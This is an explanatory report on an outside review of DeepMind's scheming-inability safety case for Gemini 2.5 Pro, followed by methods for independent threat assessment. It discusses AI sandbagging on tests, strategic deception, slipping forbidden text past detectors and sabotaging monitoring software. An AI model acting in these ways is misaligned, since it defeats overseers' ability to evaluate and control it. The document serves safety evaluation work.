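The Knight Capital loss doesn't meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, because it was less than half of their $1 billion threshold and nobody died. The CrowdStrike outage does meet it, although DeepMind could reply that the outage did not significantly harm humanity.

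Even a severe accident is only indirect evidence about scheming. Suppose Marta, an engineer at a cloud company, reviews a change that raises the number of requests each server will accept. The automatic tests pass, so she approves it, and on the next busy day the servers fail one after another. The change would look the same to her whether a colleague wrote it by mistake or an AI wrote it to cause the outage. If mistakes can get past Marta, some sabotage can too, and it may not need to be exceptionally stealthy.

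But unlike the tired colleague, a scheming model would have to identify a change that would do great damage and also pass review. Companies make vast numbers of changes and very few are disastrous, so the model would need a good understanding of the company's systems, which is closer to situational awareness than to stealth. To distort a research programme for months, it would also have to escape suspicion each time somebody investigated a strange result.

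The CrowdStrike outage therefore refutes DeepMind's claim about humans as worded, if a billion-dollar loss counts as severe. It also casts doubt on the top claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", because that claim isn't limited to scheming and a misaligned model can also make mistakes. It is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which DeepMind's text mostly defends.

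The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind therefore can't simply dismiss the wording as a slip, and accidents are fair evidence against its assumption.

A third case, which the reviewers mention only in passing, bears more directly on scheming. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale announced that it had lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, hid unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades. He was an insider who deliberately deceived the people overseeing him, and the loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. His supervisors had failed to follow up a long series of warnings, which would weaken any argument from DeepMind that he was exceptionally stealthy. The reviewers' argument would have been stronger if they had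 put this case first.

The reviewers also checked the sources that DeepMind cited on situational awareness. One of them, a paper by Ngo and colleagues, explains why a deceptive model would need situational awareness. But it also discusses failures that don't require any, such as reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its developer scores its work. The reviewers concluded that the sources show that situational awareness matters for safety, but don't show that "basic" awareness is the right threshold.

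### How much the tests prove

Two reviewers assessed how strongly DeepMind's test results supported its claims. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They gave their answers in words, because exact probabilities would have been highly subjective.

The outside reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show stealth or situational awareness in DeepMind's own tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. Only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, it had to get forbidden text past an automatic detector. In another stealth test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which doesn't suggest that they are harmless.

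The awareness tests were also less varied than they seemed. In nine of the eleven, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model without situational awareness fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 60% of the time because it uses tools poorly. Each failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks awareness by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Someone who starts at 50% and sees eleven independent failures should end up more than 99% sure that the model lacks awareness. If the eleven results provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, she should be about 80% sure.

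The tests may also be weakest against the model that DeepMind most needs to detect. A model might recognise a test and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This requires some situational awareness, so a highly aware model could score as low as one with no awareness. DeepMind had acknowledged the problem, but the reviewers found no argument in the safety case that ruled it out.

### The three counter-cases

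In the last step, the reviewers developed three counter-cases. Each was a structured argument that DeepMind had not justified something its conclusion depended on. The reviewers did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

The first counter-case is about the tests, and it adds a general objection to the specific ones. The reviewers say that engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can do this by testing a system only from the outside. The arithmetic supports them, since a tester would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of such a low rate. That is the number of trials n at which (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ falls to 5%.

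However, DeepMind inferred from the model's failure on its tests that the model was incapable of real scheming, rather than trying to estimate a failure rate. This inference holds only if the tests are easier than real scheming or require the same skills. DeepMind itself had listed the possibility that its tests were too hard or too specific, in which case failing them would be much weaker evidence that the model couldn't scheme.

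The second counter-case challenges DeepMind's assumption that people would supervise AI at least as well as they supervise employees. DeepMind did not specify who would review the model's work or how quickly they could stop it. AI can produce more than people have time to read, and reviewers who grow used to good work may stop checking it closely. Many copies of one model may also make the same mistake at once. If the model helps write the monitoring software, it could sabotage the oversight itself.

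The third counter-case is that product testing alone is never enough for a system that could cause severe harm. The company also has to show that it controls changes to the model after testing, protects the tests from tampering, has managers who can resist commercial pressure, and employs competent safety staff. This criticism would apply to many AI developers, and the reviewers say that most of the gaps they found reflect the state of the field.

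According to the reviewers, DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters (objections to the safety case) on the published list. The other ten include the breadth of the top claim, the lack of evidence for oversight, and the difference between testing a model alone and testing the system around it. This count is only a rough measure of how much of the list came from DeepMind, because the reviewers' entries aren't all equally important.

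### Reading the case before drawing the pathways

The reviewers recommend that outsiders assess pathways and evidence, first individually and then as a group, before hearing what the developer thinks. They also suggest that outsiders judge the remaining risk and the weakest parts of the argument before seeing the developer's judgement of either.

The reviewers only partly followed this advice. All six had read DeepMind's case before they drew any pathways, and they developed the pathways in a group brainstorm. DeepMind had not published a detailed pathway analysis, so the reviewers had little to copy beyond its three sabotage threats. But the case still influenced what they looked for. They drew pathways partly to find some that did not require stealth and situational awareness, and they noted whether each pathway required them.

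That is a good way to attack a premise, but it may not reveal threats unrelated to the premise. For example, the reviewers briefly mention that AI could make mass surveillance with Google's data much more powerful, whether the company, a government or a misaligned model directed it, but they leave this for further investigation.

They also kept the doubts they had written down on first reading, and checked at the end which ones the six-week structured review had not developed. They found four significant ones:

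- DeepMind looked at whether the model could scheme, and not at whether it was inclined to.
- It treated the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind described its case as an argument about inability, but partly relied on human oversight to control the model.

In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* had already raised the first doubt, noting that DeepMind's tests covered capabilities but not propensities. DeepMind has also worked on this question, in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*.

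Three of the four doubts are about how DeepMind framed the problem. During the structured review, the team went through DeepMind's argument claim by claim, and a question such as "why argue from ability at all?" doesn't belong to any single claim. The reviewers may have lost sight of their broader doubts as they worked through the details, which is the kind of narrowing to expect given the experiments on auditors and designers.

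But the reviewers may simply have run out of time, as they say themselves. The second counter-case also took up part of the third doubt by questioning how effective the monitoring would be. If the review did narrow, its method could have been the cause, rather than DeepMind's case. All four doubts arose after the reviewers had read the case, so they can't show what the team would have thought of without it. A second team that drew its pathways before reading the case would have been a useful comparison.

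### DeepMind's side

The reviewers could do this work only because DeepMind had published its argument and made its tests freely available. They praised the tests as thoughtful and the case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses. Some of the documents they found missing, such as a hazard log, may exist inside the company. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), DeepMind said that AISI and other outside testers had also checked Gemini 2.5, although its critics complained that the company had given no substantive detail about external evaluations.

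DeepMind may also have meant the case mainly as research. The reviewers couldn't tell, and chose to judge it by the standards for deciding whether to deploy a model. Google had already released Gemini 2.5 Pro by early April 2025, about a month before DeepMind published the case (Fortune, *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, 2025). In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". If the case was a research sketch, leaving out many of the missing documents was not a serious fault.

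However, DeepMind later relied on the same reasoning in a November 2025 report on one of its products, Gemini 3 Pro. The company reported that outside testers had found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but said this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Gemini 3 Pro had solved one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests. DeepMind still called this part of its assessment exploratory, but it used the argument to play down an outside evaluator's finding, which makes the reviewers' doubts about the argument more important.

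DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. On 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, it issued a new version of its framework that addresses some of the same problems. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines internal deployment as use by Google employees, and names high-risk uses such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. It also allows DeepMind to consider how a model is inclined to behave as well as what it can do. It still does not define severe harm by an amount of money or number of lives lost. DeepMind may have seen a draft of the review by then, but nothing shows that the review prompted these changes.

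The new framework also links stealth and situational awareness to "significant" harm, a level below severe. In the category covering misalignment and AI research, only models that can greatly accelerate or automate that research reach the severe level. Google DeepMind says it monitors the reasoning and actions of its later model, Gemini 4 Argon, stops the model when necessary, and seals its sandboxes before high-risk tests. Such measures could limit the damage even if a model had the abilities that DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked.

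## Which procedures keep a threat assessment independent?

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case advised outsiders to work out risk pathways before hearing the developer's view, but they had read the case themselves by the time they drew their own. A team that wanted to follow the advice strictly could combine methods from forensic science and safety engineering:

1. The evaluators receive facts about the system, but not the safety argument.
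2. Each member lists threats alone.
3. The group merges the lists and dates the result.
4. Only then does the group open the developer's case.
5. The evaluators record every difference between the two lists and resolve it in writing.

The evidence for these steps comes from different fields, and there is little of it for some steps. How well the whole procedure would work on an AI safety case is partly guesswork.

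Suppose a pharmacy chain plans to let an AI agent handle repeat prescriptions. The agent reads doctors' orders, tells a packing robot which pills to put in which bag, and messages patients when their bags are ready. The developer has written a safety case covering nine risk pathways. Three evaluators, Hana, Joel and Birgit, have four weeks to assess it.

### Facts first, without the argument

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they compare DNA. A crime-scene sample may be degraded or contain DNA from several people, and an analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may read an ambiguous sample as matching it. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed that the analyst first interpret the crime-scene sample and write down which genetic variants would include or exclude a person. She then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA she would expect to find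 there, such as the victim, and calculates how common other possible contributors are in the population. She sees the suspect's profile only after recording all this.

The analyst can read the sample without the suspect's profile, so she loses little by waiting for it. A safety case is harder to withhold because it is often also the best description of the system, so somebody has to separate the facts from the argument. Hana's team needs to know what the agent can read and change, how many prescriptions it handles, which staff can overrule it and what went wrong in trials. It doesn't yet need the nine pathways, the developer's risk estimates or the reasons for thinking the agent is safe.

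Safeguards are harder to classify. If Hana reads that the agent rejects any dose above the legal maximum, she learns how the system behaves, but also that the developer was worried about overdoses. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extends sequential unmasking to expert decisions in general, because people can reach different decisions when they see the same information in a different order. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, the expanded method gives experts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. By those criteria, Hana should see the agent's permissions at the start, the safeguards after she has finished a first list, and the developer's argument last.

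*A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, an American centre for research on forensic evidence, presents a worksheet that helps laboratories apply the method to their cases. However, the worksheet's creators were still recruiting laboratories for the initial testing when CSAFE publicised it.

Who writes down the facts also matters. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines software that uses a language model to analyse hazards. One of the software's own hazards it includes is a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A description can also mislead people when nobody has tampered with it. For example, the pharmacy's developer may not know that some branches still receive doctors' cancellations by fax, which the agent can't read. Joel learns this only by visiting a branch and asking.

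Krane and colleagues suggest using a case manager, a qualified person who knows the whole case, decides what to test and keeps irrelevant information from the analyst. In an AI evaluation, a colleague of Hana's could read everything the developer sends, write the fact pack and answer the team's questions. That would be better than having the developer do it, but Krane and colleagues warn that a case manager may accidentally leak information. For example, if Joel asks about faxes and the case manager says "good question", Joel learns something about the safety case.

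### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

A serious objection to blind assessment is that people who don't run a system may misunderstand it. The European ASSURANCE project shows how much these misunderstandings can matter. Between 1998 and 2001, seven expert teams each analysed the risks of the same ammonia store (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places to load ships and lorries. The teams shared the same documents and one site visit, and each team received the answers to all the teams' questions.

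Some of the seven teams worked back from a possible accident to its causes, some worked forward from the failure of single devices, and others used checklists. Their scenarios differed considerably in detail, but all seven teams identified the most important hazardous events.

Seven teams with different methods found the same main dangers at an ammonia store, which is evidence against expecting too much from separate lists. But experts already know how such plants fail, and nobody has comparable experience of an AI agent that runs a pharmacy. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn against applying the finding to accident prevention, because hazard-finding techniques differ greatly in how well they identify possible hazards and ways to prevent them.

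The teams disagreed far more about how often accidents would happen. For the rupture of one ten-inch pipe, their estimates ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years. Much of the gap came from different assumptions about facts that the plant's staff could have supplied. The teams assumed anywhere from 10 to 900 metres of pipe, and one team assumed the pipe was in use for 8,000 hours a year while another assumed 20. When everyone used the same length and hours, the highest estimate was only about six times the lowest.

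Lauridsen and colleagues say that, with one exception, agreeing on such facts reduced the disagreement to a factor of roughly 10 to 100. But in their table, the estimates for a burst tank on a lorry moved further apart, from differing by a factor of about 150 to differing by a factor of more than 3,000.

Some disagreements arose because teams interpreted the same term differently. When asked about a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the tank would vanish and release everything into the air. Others assumed that the steel tank would break but the concrete wall around it would hold, and one team assumed that part of the roof would fail. A fact pack therefore needs definitions as well as measurements, and evaluators need a way to ask questions throughout the blind stage.

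### Listing threats alone

If the evaluators start with a discussion, they can influence one another much as the developer's safety case would influence them. For example, if Joel begins by describing a hacker who diverts bags of opioids, Hana and Birgit may spend the morning thinking about hackers.

Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, argues that a second examiner who knows the first examiner's conclusion cannot independently verify it, because whatever caused an error the first time may cause it again. In April 2024, an Oregon court excluded evidence that a second firearms examiner had confirmed a colleague's conclusions, because the second examiner knew those conclusions before starting.

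In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) suggest having several examiners each assess difficult evidence alone, then work towards a consensus before any of them sees the suspect's sample. They offer this as a sensible precaution, not as the result of a trial.

The three evaluators might find more threats by working apart. If each would find 40% of the threats alone and their misses are unrelated, together they find 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If Hana and Birgit only add detail to Joel's ideas, the group finds 40%. A real team would probably fall somewhere in between, because its members share some blind spots even when they work apart.

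### Starting from losses

An evaluator who works alone still needs a way to find hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that AI developers mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but don't describe any systematic method for finding hazards. It proposes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed for complex systems and which engineers use in aviation, rail and defence.

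STPA has four stages. Hana first writes down the losses that people want to avoid, such as a patient coming to harm or going without medicine, or a stranger learning about a patient's illness. She also lists the hazards, the system states that could lead to those losses. Next she draws who or what controls what. Doctors instruct the agent, the agent commands the packing robot, and a pharmacist can stop both. She adds the information that comes back, such as stock levels and patients' complaints.

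She then takes each command in turn and asks how it could be unsafe. For the agent's command to release a bag, she might write:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | A diabetic patient runs out of insulin |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | A patient receives a drug that her doctor has cancelled |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | A bag goes out before the pharmacist has checked it |
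| The agent stops too soon or carries on too long | A two-week course of steroids continues for three months |

In the last stage, Hana looks for ways each of these could happen. The steroids might continue because the doctor's cancellation arrived by fax, even though the fax machine, the agent and the robot all worked as designed. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson says a main reason for the method is that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between parts that haven't failed.

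STPA gives Hana a route to threats that doesn't pass through the developer's list, provided that she chooses the losses herself.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students into three groups, who applied STPA and two older methods to software for train doors, car brakes and aircraft collision warnings. One older method is used to trace an accident back to its causes, and the other is used to work out how each component might fail. The students identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA, but needed more time. They had little experience with any of the methods, so professionals might get different results, and a longer list of requirements doesn't necessarily include the most important ones.

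Professionals have tried STPA too. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes workshops and seminars for 59 staff of the American nuclear regulator. The participants found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. This was training rather than a controlled comparison, and John Thomas, who led it, co-wrote the STPA handbook.

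The staff also cautioned that the quality of an analysis depends on the team's competence and its starting information, and that people need practice with an expert to learn the method. They were particularly concerned about applications whose safety rests largely on a claim that STPA or a similar method has identified every significant hazard. Evaluators should be equally careful about claiming that their own lists are complete.

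STPA can also take a long time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. METR had only two weeks to write its first draft on Claude Opus 4.6. However, Mylius notes that a team can get useful results from a modest effort if it starts with the most serious losses.

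Blind evaluators will waste some of that time. Birgit reads in the fact pack that the agent "has access to" doctors' orders, takes this to mean that it can change them, and spends a day working out what might follow, but the agent can only read them. She could have avoided this by asking the case manager, so the team should check the facts behind a threat before developing it at length.

### Merging and dating the list

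When the evaluators meet, they should combine duplicates and keep everything else, including ideas that only one person had and the others dislike. A vote at this stage would tend to remove unusual threats, and finding those is the main reason for having evaluators make separate lists.

Evaluators should also record how confident they are in each entry. Dror, Thompson and colleagues want forensic examiners to record their confidence before they see the suspect's sample, because a later change of mind means more if the examiner was sure at first. If Hana calls the steroid pathway "very plausible" on Wednesday and drops it the following Monday, she should have to explain what she learned in between.

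The team then dates the list and gives a copy to someone outside it, such as the case manager. Without a dated copy, nobody can later tell which threats the evaluators thought of themselves, and the evaluators may misremember. The developer's case also needs a fixed version, because otherwise the developer could hear about the steroids, add them to its case, and appear to have known all along.

### Opening the developer's case

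The pharmacy team's merged list has 12 pathways. When the evaluators open the developer's case, they find that six of its nine pathways match theirs. That leaves three that only the developer had listed and six that only they had. They write down what happens to each difference, for example:

| Pathway | Who listed it | What the evaluators decided |
|---|---|---|
| A course of steroids continues after the doctor cancels it | Evaluators, high confidence | Open until the developer tests the agent at branches that use fax |
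| The agent changes a doctor's order | Evaluators, low confidence | The agent has no permission to do this; the entry stays, marked "ruled out" |
| After a power cut, the robot reuses the previous patient's label | Developer | Added; the fact pack didn't mention that the robot prints labels |
| Pharmacists stop checking bags because the agent is rarely wrong | Evaluators, medium confidence | The developer considers this outside its scope; the evaluators disagree and will report it |

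Forensic scientists have disagreed about how freely an analyst should be able to revise her reading of a crime-scene sample after seeing the suspect's sample. The 2008 proposal allowed unlimited changes if she documented them. Dror and colleagues replied that documenting a change only makes possible bias easier to see. They cite an FBI study of fingerprint examiners in which one wrong identification involved substantial changes to the initial analysis after the examiner had seen the suspect's print.

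They suggest that a laboratory could limit the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. It could also ask another examiner, who doesn't know the result, to review any change to a confident judgement. For a list of threats, allowing additions but no deletions is probably best, because deleting a real threat could do serious harm and an extra entry only adds a line of text. The evaluators can still record why they ruled something out.

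Even in forensic science, it is uncertain how much these procedures help. *Sequential Unmasking* includes a letter from Jeffrey Wells, a biologist who objected to the original proposal. He argued that because nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, nobody would know whether the new procedure had helped. Krane and colleagues agreed that the field needed more research, but thought it would be foolish to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune to such a common human tendency.

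In another letter, Brent Ostrum examined the eight studies cited in reply and found that several had tested only students. The studies of professionals had mixed results. A study of 180 mental health experts found no statistically significant bias, and misleading stories moved fingerprint experts away from a match more easily than towards one. For threat assessment, the better evidence that order matters is probably the experiment in which auditors found an accounting error more often if they made their own estimate before seeing the client's figure.

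Opening the case too late is also a problem, because a good list of threats doesn't show whether the developer's hardest claims are true. The pharmacy's developer claims that the agent recognises dangerous combinations of drugs. To check this, Birgit has to study the test data, find out who chose the combinations and run new ones, which could take two weeks. If the team spends most of its four weeks perfecting its own list, it will finish with a good account of what might go wrong but no opinion on the claim that matters most to patients. The evaluators should therefore agree in advance when to open the case. If they spend three working days on the blind stage, they will have 17 left for everything else.

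### One blind team and one informed team

A developer or regulator with enough money can avoid this trade-off by appointing two teams. The informed team reads the safety case on the first day and starts on the hard claims. The blind team works from the fact pack and lists threats. The teams compare results only after the blind team has dated its list. The informed team can then test any new threats, since it already knows the system well.

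The closest precedent in forensic science is a case manager working alongside an analyst who doesn't know the suspect's profile. Dror recommends a similar separation throughout criminal investigations. For example, the person who collects fingerprints at a crime scene shouldn't also compare them in the laboratory, because she has seen too much information irrelevant to the comparison. The two AI teams likewise need separate meetings and files, which is difficult in a small organisation where staff mix informally.

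Two teams cost more and need more qualified people. If only six people in the country can judge a claim about drug combinations, using three of them to list threats may be a poor choice. The blind team could instead include a pharmacist, a delivery driver and a patient, none of whom needs to understand the developer's statistics.

One pair of teams can't show whether reading a safety case narrows people's thinking. The ammonia teams gave very different estimates after reading the same documents, so a blind team and an informed team would probably differ for reasons unrelated to blinding. Measuring the effect would require assigning evaluators to the two conditions at random and repeating the exercise on many systems.

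### Estimating what both lists missed

Comparing two separate lists can also give a rough estimate of how many threats nobody has found. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

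In the pharmacy example, the evaluators found six of the developer's nine pathways, or two thirds. If they found two thirds of all the pathways too, then their 12 are two thirds of the total, which must be 18. In general, if one list has *a* entries, the other has *b* and they share *m*, the estimate is:

N = a × b / m = 9 × 12 / 6 = 18

The two lists contain 9 + 12 − 6 = 15 different pathways, so about three are missing from both.

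If the evaluators had read the developer's case first, copied all nine pathways and added three of their own, their list would still have 12 entries, but all nine of the developer's would be on it. The estimate would be 9 × 12 / 9 = 12, and no threats would seem to be missing. Copying produces this overlap whatever the true number of threats, so a high overlap is evidence that few threats are missing only if the developer and the evaluators compiled their lists separately.

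The estimate depends on several assumptions, and they rarely hold exactly:

- **The lists are independent.** Finding a threat on one list must not make it more or less likely to appear on the other. People who trained together tend to miss the same threats, which makes the estimate too low. An evaluator who specialises in whatever developers neglect makes it too high.
- **Threats are equally easy to find.** It is enough for this to be true of one of the lists, but some threats are more obvious than others to almost everybody.
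- **Both authors looked for the same kinds of threat.** If the developer deliberately excluded delivery problems, those threats had no chance of appearing on its list, so their absence says nothing about how well it searched.
- **The evaluators can tell when two entries match.** "Wrong medicine" might be one pathway or five, depending on who writes the list.
- **The system stays the same.** A software update between the two lists may add threats or remove them.

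If some threats are easier to find than others, the formula can greatly underestimate the total, even if the authors never meet. Suppose there are ten obvious threats and ten obscure ones, and each author has a 90% chance of finding any obvious threat and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each list will have ten entries and the lists will share 8.2, so the formula gives a total of about 12. The two lists together contain nearly that many, so the search looks almost complete, although about eight of the 20 threats are on neither list.

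Small numbers make the estimate unstable too. If the pharmacy team decided that one of the six matches was really two different threats, the overlap would fall to five and the estimate would rise from 18 to nearly 22. The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning. If it suggests that several threats are missing, the evaluators have good reason to keep looking, but if it suggests that none are, they have learned little, especially about obscure threats.

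### When to read the case first

A blind stage isn't worth the time for some assignments. If a developer asks whether one test supports one claim, the evaluator needs to see both. A team that has only a few days, or that assessed the previous version of a system and only has to check what has changed, should probably spend its time on the developer's argument. In a field as well understood as ammonia storage, evaluators may be able to identify the main threats from a good checklist with less effort than a blind team would need to discover them.

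Dror also recognises limits to blinding. He wouldn't withhold information that is very relevant and only slightly biasing, although he might withhold information that is only mildly relevant and extremely biasing. A developer's safety case is often both very relevant and quite biasing, which is a reason to delay showing it to evaluators for a few days, but not to withhold it for the whole assessment.

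Involving outsiders early can be better still if the developer hasn't finished the design. Thomas and colleagues recommend bringing engineers, designers and regulators together before they have made the main decisions, because changes are cheaper then and the relationship is less likely to become adversarial. If Joel had joined the pharmacy project at that stage, the developer might have connected the agent to the fax machines before writing any safety case. But he would then have helped build the system and shape its threat model, so somebody else would have to write the independent list.

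Blinding may also be impossible, because the safety case is public or because experienced evaluators know the developer's arguments from earlier reviews, as METR knew Anthropic's. Evaluators can still list the threats they see before reading the new version. They could also ask one or two newcomers to complete a threat list from the fact pack before anyone explains how the developer sees the problem.

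## How do separate adversary estimates compare?

In a blind threat assessment, evaluators start with the system and consider what harm it could do. People who protect nuclear plants and banks often start with the attacker instead, and someone other than the defender writes some or all of the attacker's description. This description, called an adversary estimate, covers the attacker's aims, abilities and likely methods, and is separate from the defender's argument.

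The term "separate adversary estimate" has no settled meaning in AI evaluation. Documents with different names can serve the same purpose, so it is more useful to compare them by who wrote them, what information the writers had, whether they finished before the defender made its argument, and whether the defender could change the document. Suppose an AI company wants to show that nobody could steal its model's weights. If an outside team has already written that a criminal gang with $1 million would probably bribe an engineer, the company has to explain how it would stop a bribed engineer. If the company writes its own description of the gang, it may describe one that it already knows how to stop.

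Safety cases come mostly from industries that worry about accidental failures, such as a corroding pipe. Security specialists face opponents who search for the weakest point in a safety argument, so they have had more reason to care who describes the threat.

### The design basis threat in nuclear security

A government authority, rather than the plant's operator, usually decides how many armed intruders a nuclear plant's guards must be able to stop. It does so in a document called a design basis threat. The main international guide to writing one is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), which is meant for governments, regulators and operators.

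Intelligence agencies, police, armed forces and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about possible attackers. For each attacker they consider at least 20 characteristics, including weapons, funding, computer skills and readiness to risk death. The lead authority then picks out the attackers who could cause an unacceptable release of radiation, groups them into types, and adapts these types to particular sites. The regulator gives the adapted types to the operator, who works out attack scenarios with the regulator and designs the site's defences against them. The regulator then judges the design.

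The IAEA warns authorities not to leave an attacker out of the design basis threat because a site's existing defences would defeat it. If they did, the operator might later remove those defences, since no listed threat would require them. The same could happen at the AI company if its security team left bribery out of the estimate because two people must approve every download of the weights. A year later, a manager trying to speed up work might find no threat in the estimate that the two-person rule protects against, and abolish the rule.

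The IAEA also advises caution about dismissing a highly capable attacker only because it seems to lack a motive. Authorities should record why they excluded any attacker, and reconsider if they learn something new.

Operators still have some influence. They report threats specific to their sites and may comment on what defending against a proposed threat would cost them, but the authority makes the final decision. The authority can also lower the attacker's assumed abilities because of cost. Above a certain level of ability, the government is mainly responsible for defence, because no private operator could be expected to fight off a foreign army. A design basis threat is therefore partly a decision about who has to defend against what, and a reader who took it as a forecast would underestimate the most capable attackers.

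In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two such documents, one for sabotage and one for theft of nuclear material, and reviews the intelligence behind them every 12 months, according to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC's staff proposed assuming a stronger attacker. The nuclear industry objected to some of the proposals, including certain weapons, and the NRC changed some of them. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence, but in 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the process created the appearance that the NRC had considered what the industry could afford to defend against as well as what terrorists could do. An authority can avoid this suspicion by publishing, or at least recording, its estimate of the attacker before anyone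 discusses the cost of defense.

### Threat-led testing of banks

European financial regulators separate the roles differently. Under the European Central Bank (ECB)'s *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), hired attackers try to break into a bank's live systems, using scenarios based on intelligence about real criminals and hostile states. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, provides for such tests at selected financial firms, according to the ECB's guide for the banks it supervises (2025). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules.

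A small control team inside the bank manages the test, and the staff who defend its computers don't know about it. An outside company, the threat intelligence provider, spends four to six weeks studying the bank and its likely attackers. It writes a long list of scenarios, and the participants choose at least three. Testers turn these into a plan over another two or three weeks, then attack for at least 12 weeks. A test manager from the public authority follows the whole process and can refuse to recognise a test that breaks the rules.

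The bank may sometimes use its own staff as testers, but the intelligence provider must always be external. One company can supply both the intelligence and the testers if it keeps the two groups of staff apart and neither reports to the other. This gives some protection against testers who want the report to recommend attacks they already know how to carry out. The separation isn't complete, because the testers also comment on the draft report and help develop the scenarios.

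Although the provider is external, the bank has considerable influence over its work. The bank hires the provider, chooses which of its own functions the test will cover, supplies its own threat register, and comments on the draft report. The leader of the bank's control team then selects or adapts the scenarios, with advice from the provider, the testers and the test manager. If the bank has overlooked a threat, its register could lead the provider to overlook it too, and a bank that feared a particular scenario could argue against it.

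The authority has a good chance of noticing, since the test manager attends the meeting where the provider presents the long list and must approve the final report. An AI evaluator could copy this by keeping both the list of proposed attacks and the list of chosen ones. If an outside expert proposed 12 attacks on a model and the developer chose three, a reader could learn a lot from the other nine.

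The ECB wants scenarios to reflect what real attackers do rather than everything that is theoretically possible, though one of the three scenarios may use methods that nobody has tried yet. This balance makes sense for banks because criminals have used computers to steal from them for decades. There are far fewer precedents for an AI system misleading its own developer, so an evaluator who followed the same rule would have to fit most of the interesting threats into that one scenario.

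### Threat reports for American weapons

The United States tests new weapons against an official account of what an enemy could do to them. *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT)*, a page on the defence purchasing reference site AcqNotes, describes the current version, called a VOLT report. A military service or another component of the Department of Defense writes the report. The Defense Intelligence Agency must validate reports for the largest programmes, but the component validates its own reports for smaller ones. A weapon that the Pentagon's independent testing office oversees needs its own report, unless that office and the official who approves the programme both waive the requirement.

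The VOLT report replaced an earlier one that served the same readers. According to AcqNotes' *System Threat Assessment Report (STAR)*, the older report assessed an adversary's ability to neutralise or degrade the weapon and gave the weapon's developers and testers the same approved threat.

Validation matters because a weapon's sponsor may want the enemy to look stronger at one stage and weaker at another. If the navy is developing a radar, it helps to describe the enemy's jammers as excellent when asking Congress for money, but the navy would prefer to describe them as feeble once the radar is due for testing. An intelligence agency that gains nothing from either result can keep the description consistent. Similarly, an AI company may stress how dangerous AI could become when it seeks influence over policy, and how safe its own model is when it wants to launch.

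An error in a programme's VOLT report, or an equivalent, can weaken its defences, because DoD policy treats cybersecurity controls as targeted responses to the threats in that report. A method of attack missing from the report may get no control. Staff also have to know how to use the report, and GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2016) found that the Pentagon had no certification for some of the staff who bring intelligence into weapons programmes.

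### RAND's classes of attacker

AI companies already have an outside description of one kind of adversary. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, sorted the people who might steal a model's weights into five classes. They defined each class by a rough equivalent in people, time and money:

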